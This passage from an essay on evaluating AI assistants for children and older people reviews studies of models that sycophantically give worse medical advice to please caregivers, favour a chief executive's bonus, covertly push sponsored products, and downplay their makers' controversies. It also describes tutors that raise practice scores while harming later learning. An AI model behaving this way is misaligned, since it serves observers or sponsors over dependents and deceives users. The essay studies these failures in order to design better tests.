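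In 112 of the cases about older people, the patient could plausibly have asked for advice himself, so the researchers tested these cases both with the patient asking and with his adult child asking. A preference for worse care increased inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when the patient expressed it and by 33.4 points when his child did. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 8.3 points lower for the child to 4.5 points higher.

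The advisers therefore gave in to whoever was typing, rather than favouring caregivers over patients. That is still a problem for dependents, because a patient who can make his own decisions may refuse recommended care, but his daughter's preference doesn't have the same authority. The advisers also seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. When the caregiver wanted worse care, the advisers asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in 13% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and in 18% of the final replies in conversations where the advice never went wrong.

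In the children's cases, an instruction to put the patient's care first reduced inappropriate advice from 57% to 42% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover simulated caregivers who wanted worse care and also had an assigned manner, such as seeking reassurance. Real caregivers may give up sooner, so the percentages don't estimate how often patients come to harm.

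An evaluator can vary people's information instead of their wishes, as the picture experiment did with typists and helpers. For example, a daughter might tell an assistant that her father loves bingo, while he says he hates it and misses his garden. The evaluator could then check whose account the assistant used to plan his week.

### An assistant with a boss

The observer may not be in the conversation. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on how much to cut from research or marketing. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The researchers varied whether the forecast just reached or just missed that target, and whether the assistant reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

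When the forecast missed the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor recommended an extra 4.3%. Because any adviser might have a legitimate reason to respond to a shortfall, So and Imas counted only the 3.8-point difference as loyalty to the chief executive. The evidence for it is weak (p = 0.065, on a one-sided test). In a follow-up with a clearer result, the assistant always reported to the chief executive. Missing the target raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was a colleague's. Recommendations about spending that couldn't affect the bonus did not detectably change.

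Evaluators could adapt this design to a nursing home. They would ask an assistant whether an unsteady resident should have a bed alarm, keeping the resident's own risk the same each time. They would vary whether the assistant reported to the home's manager or to an independent advocate for residents, and whether one more fall would lower the home's rating by one star. If the threat to the rating made the assistant recommend an alarm more often, and did so mainly when it reported to the manager, the assistant would be protecting the home's rating.

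### Hidden sponsors

Advertisers can influence an assistant without its users noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had designated as sponsored. Of those using a search page that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

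Fewer than one in four people in that chatbot group noticed any bias. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, but no more confident that their book suited them. The chatbot would therefore have scored higher on a satisfaction survey, and the survey would not have revealed the sponsorship.

Labels may help a little. When Salvi and colleagues warned people and marked the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which wasn't significantly lower than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a randomised study of 1,500 people, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, though about a fifth of those who saw the disclosure didn't recall it afterwards. Labels would probably help a small child even less.

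Disclosure could do more for evaluators. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(product | sponsor's intervention) − P(product | no intervention)

A "Sponsored" label shows that a product is sponsored, but not whether the assistant has been instructed to persuade people to choose it. Salvi and colleagues could test sponsored listings with and without that instruction because they controlled the chatbot. When it listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. Instructing it to persuade raised that to 61.2%, an increase of 34.4 percentage points. For outsiders to make the same comparison, a company would have to disclose when a sponsor's arrangement was active and which part of the system it affected, and let auditors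 run the same requests with it switched off.

Auditors would need to repeat the comparison for different kinds of user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 18 of 23 models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An average over all users would hide a difference like this, and could hide a worse result for children.

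An assistant can influence a user without mentioning a product that could be labelled. Qiu and Mei distinguish naming a product from framing a topic in its favour, steering the user's next action, and shaping her preferences over time. A maths tutor sponsored by a tablet maker might never mention tablets but keep suggesting exercises that need one. An auditor could detect this only by comparing the tutor's suggestions with those of an unsponsored version.

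If a company won't cooperate, outsiders can sometimes compare its assistant with its competitors'. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably models treated news stories about their own maker and about other AI companies, and found that some played down their makers' controversies. Lawmakers may prefer a simpler rule for children. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill by the US senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Regulators would still need such a comparison to catch a company that ignored the ban.

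### What pupils can do without the tutor

Randomised trials have already found that some AI tutors improve practice without improving later learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school maths pupils. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All later took an exam without AI.

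| Tutor | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| GPT-4 that gives hints | +127% | No detectable deficit |

A developer who reported only practice scores could present both tutors as great successes. The hints apparently prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this isn't evidence that students learned more.

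Other experiments have found a similar reversal. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments on maths and reading in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it, but reduced their persistence and performance on later tasks without it. The primary paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), reports that people working on fractions could ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or full solutions, and that their pay didn't depend on getting problems right. They therefore had little reason to do the work themselves.

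AI doesn't always reduce learning, though. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test right afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later gain could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Across 14 other studies they reviewed, the average gain was 0.19.

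Graders scored the first essays of students who had AI write for them 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, when both groups wrote unaided, the students who had used AI this way scored 0.14 below. There were probably fewer than ten of them, and they chose to use AI this way, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a grader who used the first essays to identify the students who had learned most would have been badly misled.

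Trials can also mislead if dependents drop out. Suppose the school had started 540 pupils on tutor B, and 40 found it so demanding that they left before the test. If all 40 would have failed, B's true pass rate would have been 56%, and its lead over A would have been less than four points, which could be due to chance. The school should try to test every pupil it assigned, including those who stopped using the tutor.

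### False alarms

An assistant that observers like more than dependents do may still be serving the dependents. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, pupils might well prefer the ordinary GPT-4, which gave them solutions, while their teachers might prefer the version that gave hints. Judging by the exam, the teachers would be right. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares a trustworthy assistant to a guardian, who acts in a child's best interests and so has to refuse some requests. To tell whether a restriction protects the dependent or serves the observer, an evaluator can check whether it improves the dependent's later outcomes and whether the assistant still recommends it when the observer has nothing to gain.

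Dependents may also lack important information when they judge an assistant. A man might reject a companion device because he wrongly thinks it films him. The evaluator should explain that it has no camera and ask again, and if he still objects, take the objection seriously. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told people which books had sponsors and let them reconsider. In the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had wanted their book still did.

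Noisy judges can exaggerate a real problem. In Mishra and colleagues' study, two medical trainees checked 60 conversations for where, if anywhere, the advice first went wrong. The model judge agreed with one trainee 80% of the time and with the other 73%, while the trainees agreed with each other 78% of the time, so the judge looked about as reliable as a person. But on a matched subset of these conversations, the trainees found that the caregiver's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20 and 17 percentage points, while the judge put the increase at 47. All three found that the preference made advice worse, but the judge's estimate of the increase may be far too high.

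Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the five tests wrongly flagged a good assistant 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, the assistant would fail at least one of them 23% of the time. A single failure is a reason to repeat that test on new cases before accusing anyone. Failure on two tests with different weaknesses is much less likely to be a false alarm.

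### Consent and privacy

A parent or a care home usually decides whether a dependent can take part in research, but here the parent or the home may be the observer under study. A home that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, which harms its residents and also the research, since the sample may then be skewed toward better homes. An independent advocate could help with consent for people who can't give it themselves. Researchers should also treat a child who wanders off, or a resident who pushes the tablet away, as having withdrawn.

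Some tests depend on hiding something from participants. Salvi and colleagues didn't tell most participants about the sponsored books until afterwards, which is reasonable for adults choosing an e-book. A seven-year-old or a man with dementia might not understand a later explanation, and might go on trusting a recommendation that the researchers had planted. Simulated users are a better choice for tests of hidden influence on dependents, though they can't show how often it happens in real homes.

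Trials also expose some dependents to the worse assistant. The school should decide in advance how large a gap would make it stop early and move A's pupils to B. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors protected pupils by checking every message, but the trial therefore measured the AI and its supervisors together. A school that later used the AI without supervision couldn't assume the same results.

Evaluators can often manage with less personal information than they might like. The comparison between tutors A and B needs only two facts about each pupil: which tutor the pupil had and whether the pupil passed. Contractor and Reyes wanted to read students' conversations with ChatGPT, so they supplied accounts for the experiment and students didn't have to use their own. Influence that builds up over months is the hardest case because, as Qiu and Mei point out, measuring changes in people's preferences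 conflicts with protecting their privacy. To find out whether a talking toy is changing what a child wants for her birthday, a researcher could ask her every few months what she wants, without recording what she tells the toy.
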